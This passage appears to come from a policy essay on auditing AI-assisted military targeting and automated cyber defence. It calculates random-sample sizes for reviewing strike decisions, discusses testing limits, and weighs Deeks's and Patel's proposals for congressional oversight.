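American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in 40 days in the war in Iran, according to a count quoted by Just Security. Nobody could carefully review every record from that war, but auditors could draw records at random and look for faulty decisions, such as approvals by people who never opened the file.

Suppose a share *p* of the decisions is faulty. A record drawn at random is then sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such records are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty decision, the auditors need that probability to be 5 per cent or less:

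(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If one decision in a hundred is faulty, the formula gives 298.1, so the auditors need 299 records.

| Share of decisions that are faulty | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of records auditors need to check hardly depends on how many strikes there were, so sampling suits mass targeting. A sample of 299 records would be 15 per cent of the 2,000 targets in the statement about Grok, but under 2 per cent of 17,000. If each record took four hours, ten auditors would finish in three weeks. If they found no fault, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the decisions were faulty, though that could still mean up to 170 faulty decisions among the 17,000.

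The method works only if the auditors choose the records themselves from a complete list and can recognise faulty decisions. If they notice only half of the faulty decisions they examine, they need 598 records instead of 299.

GAO surveyed ten of the Pentagon's AI uses. It did not choose them at random, and it warned that its results cannot be used to estimate how common the problems are. The sample was also small. Even if it had been random, a given problem would have had a 95 per cent chance of appearing in it only if about a quarter of the Pentagon's AI uses had that problem.

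Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single disastrous error. If the Minab school had been the only faulty target among 2,000, a random sample of 299 would have missed it 85 per cent of the time. Auditors should therefore check every target that is close to a school or hospital or whose record conflicts with a public map, and sample the rest.

### One decision to start a war

In the air-base scenario, an auditor who reviews the counter-attack may well find what went wrong, but only after the war has started. There may never be a similar decision to compare it with. Useful checks on such a decision have to happen beforehand, through testing and human approval.

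The same formula shows how many tests the software would need. If the software handled 299 simulated intrusions without a mistake, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 1 per cent. But at two thousand responses a month, a 1 per cent error rate would still mean twenty wrong responses a month. To be equally confident of fewer than one wrong response a year, testers would need about 72,000 simulations without a mistake.

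Computers can simulate many attacks, but the results hold only for attacks like the simulated ones. Testers have very few real examples of an attack that would justify a war, and an enemy who imitates a third country will not attack the way they simulated. Tests are therefore more useful for rejecting a system than for proving it safe. The president and Congress would still have to set the system's limits in advance and require a person's approval for anything beyond them.

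A president who receives a recommendation usually has more time than automated cyber defences do, so a separate team could work out its own estimate from the raw data behind the 94 per cent figure before the president decides.

### Deeks's remedies and Patel's doubts

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Deeks also focuses much of her effort on approval before AI is used. Her main proposal is a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute. It would require the president to approve the riskiest uses personally, after advice from several agencies and their lawyers, and to notify Congress. The law would also keep AI out of nuclear command and control and require notice to Congress of certain decisions made with AI.

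Deeks wrote in Just Security that Congress should at least require reports if it cannot agree on more. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff, and a process for agencies to review high-risk systems together, like the one Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. She told Lawfare that if committees routinely asked officials for a system's explanation, officials would have a reason to choose systems that provide one. Congress could also withhold funding from a system until it reached a set level of accuracy.

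Patel, who reviewed the book, supports reporting to Congress but asks what members would receive. They might get the data, an inventory of systems, or simulations, and she doubts that they or their staff could evaluate this material. Random sampling would partly address her concern, because a few trained staff could read 299 complete records and learn more from them than from a general description of the system.

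She has other doubts too:

- Deeks wants agencies to explain publicly how they test systems and train users. Patel expects boilerplate, and suggests publishing summaries of the agencies' own lists of high-impact systems.
- Deeks thinks the surveillance court will ask about training data and error rates. Patel is not sure it will, and suggests that Congress require the government to disclose them.
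- Deeks hopes that technology companies will act as a check. Patel thinks this unlikely, because the companies want the government to adopt AI. Anthropic did try to set limits, but the Pentagon stopped buying from it.
- Deeks suggests an expert board like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body inside the executive branch. Patel agrees, but says the existing board would need a much wider mission and more resources. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

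Patel's best suggestion is that Congress set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices. Congress should set each minimum as a number, such as 90 staff for the test office, because officials can argue about what a vaguer requirement means. After the 2025 cuts, Congress required the defence secretary to request a "sufficient" budget for the test office. Warren and Norcross say the department is not complying, but officials can dispute what is sufficient.

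### Secrecy, speed and the president's powers

Military and intelligence officials will say that more auditors mean more leaks. Foreign spies would certainly want a complete audit trail, so the military would have to divide and encrypt it. But cleared auditors already work with secret material, and officials can release findings later. Patel points out that the government has published redacted opinions of the surveillance court, from which the public learned a good deal about long-secret surveillance programmes. The government has been less open about nuclear predelegation, where historians needed a declassification appeals panel to get the instructions.

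Concerns about speed apply mainly to approval beforehand, since software can write a log entry in a fraction of a second and auditors can draw their sample after the fighting. Requiring a person to approve each counter-attack takes time, which may sometimes matter. The political objection is harder to answer. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, doubted that Congress would restrain military AI while both parties see the United States as being in a race with China. Deeks conceded that he might be right, but hoped that cautious allies would exert some pressure and that foreign buyers would prefer well-tested American systems to Chinese ones.

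The president's lawyers would have a weaker constitutional argument against a duty to keep records and show them to cleared auditors than against a law that delayed the defence of the country until Congress or an auditor gave approval, because the duty leaves every military decision with the president. A president might still refuse to hand over the records, and a lawsuit could take years. Congress has a faster remedy because the Pentagon needs new money every year. It could make funding for a targeting system conditional on GAO certifying that its auditors had received the records they asked for.
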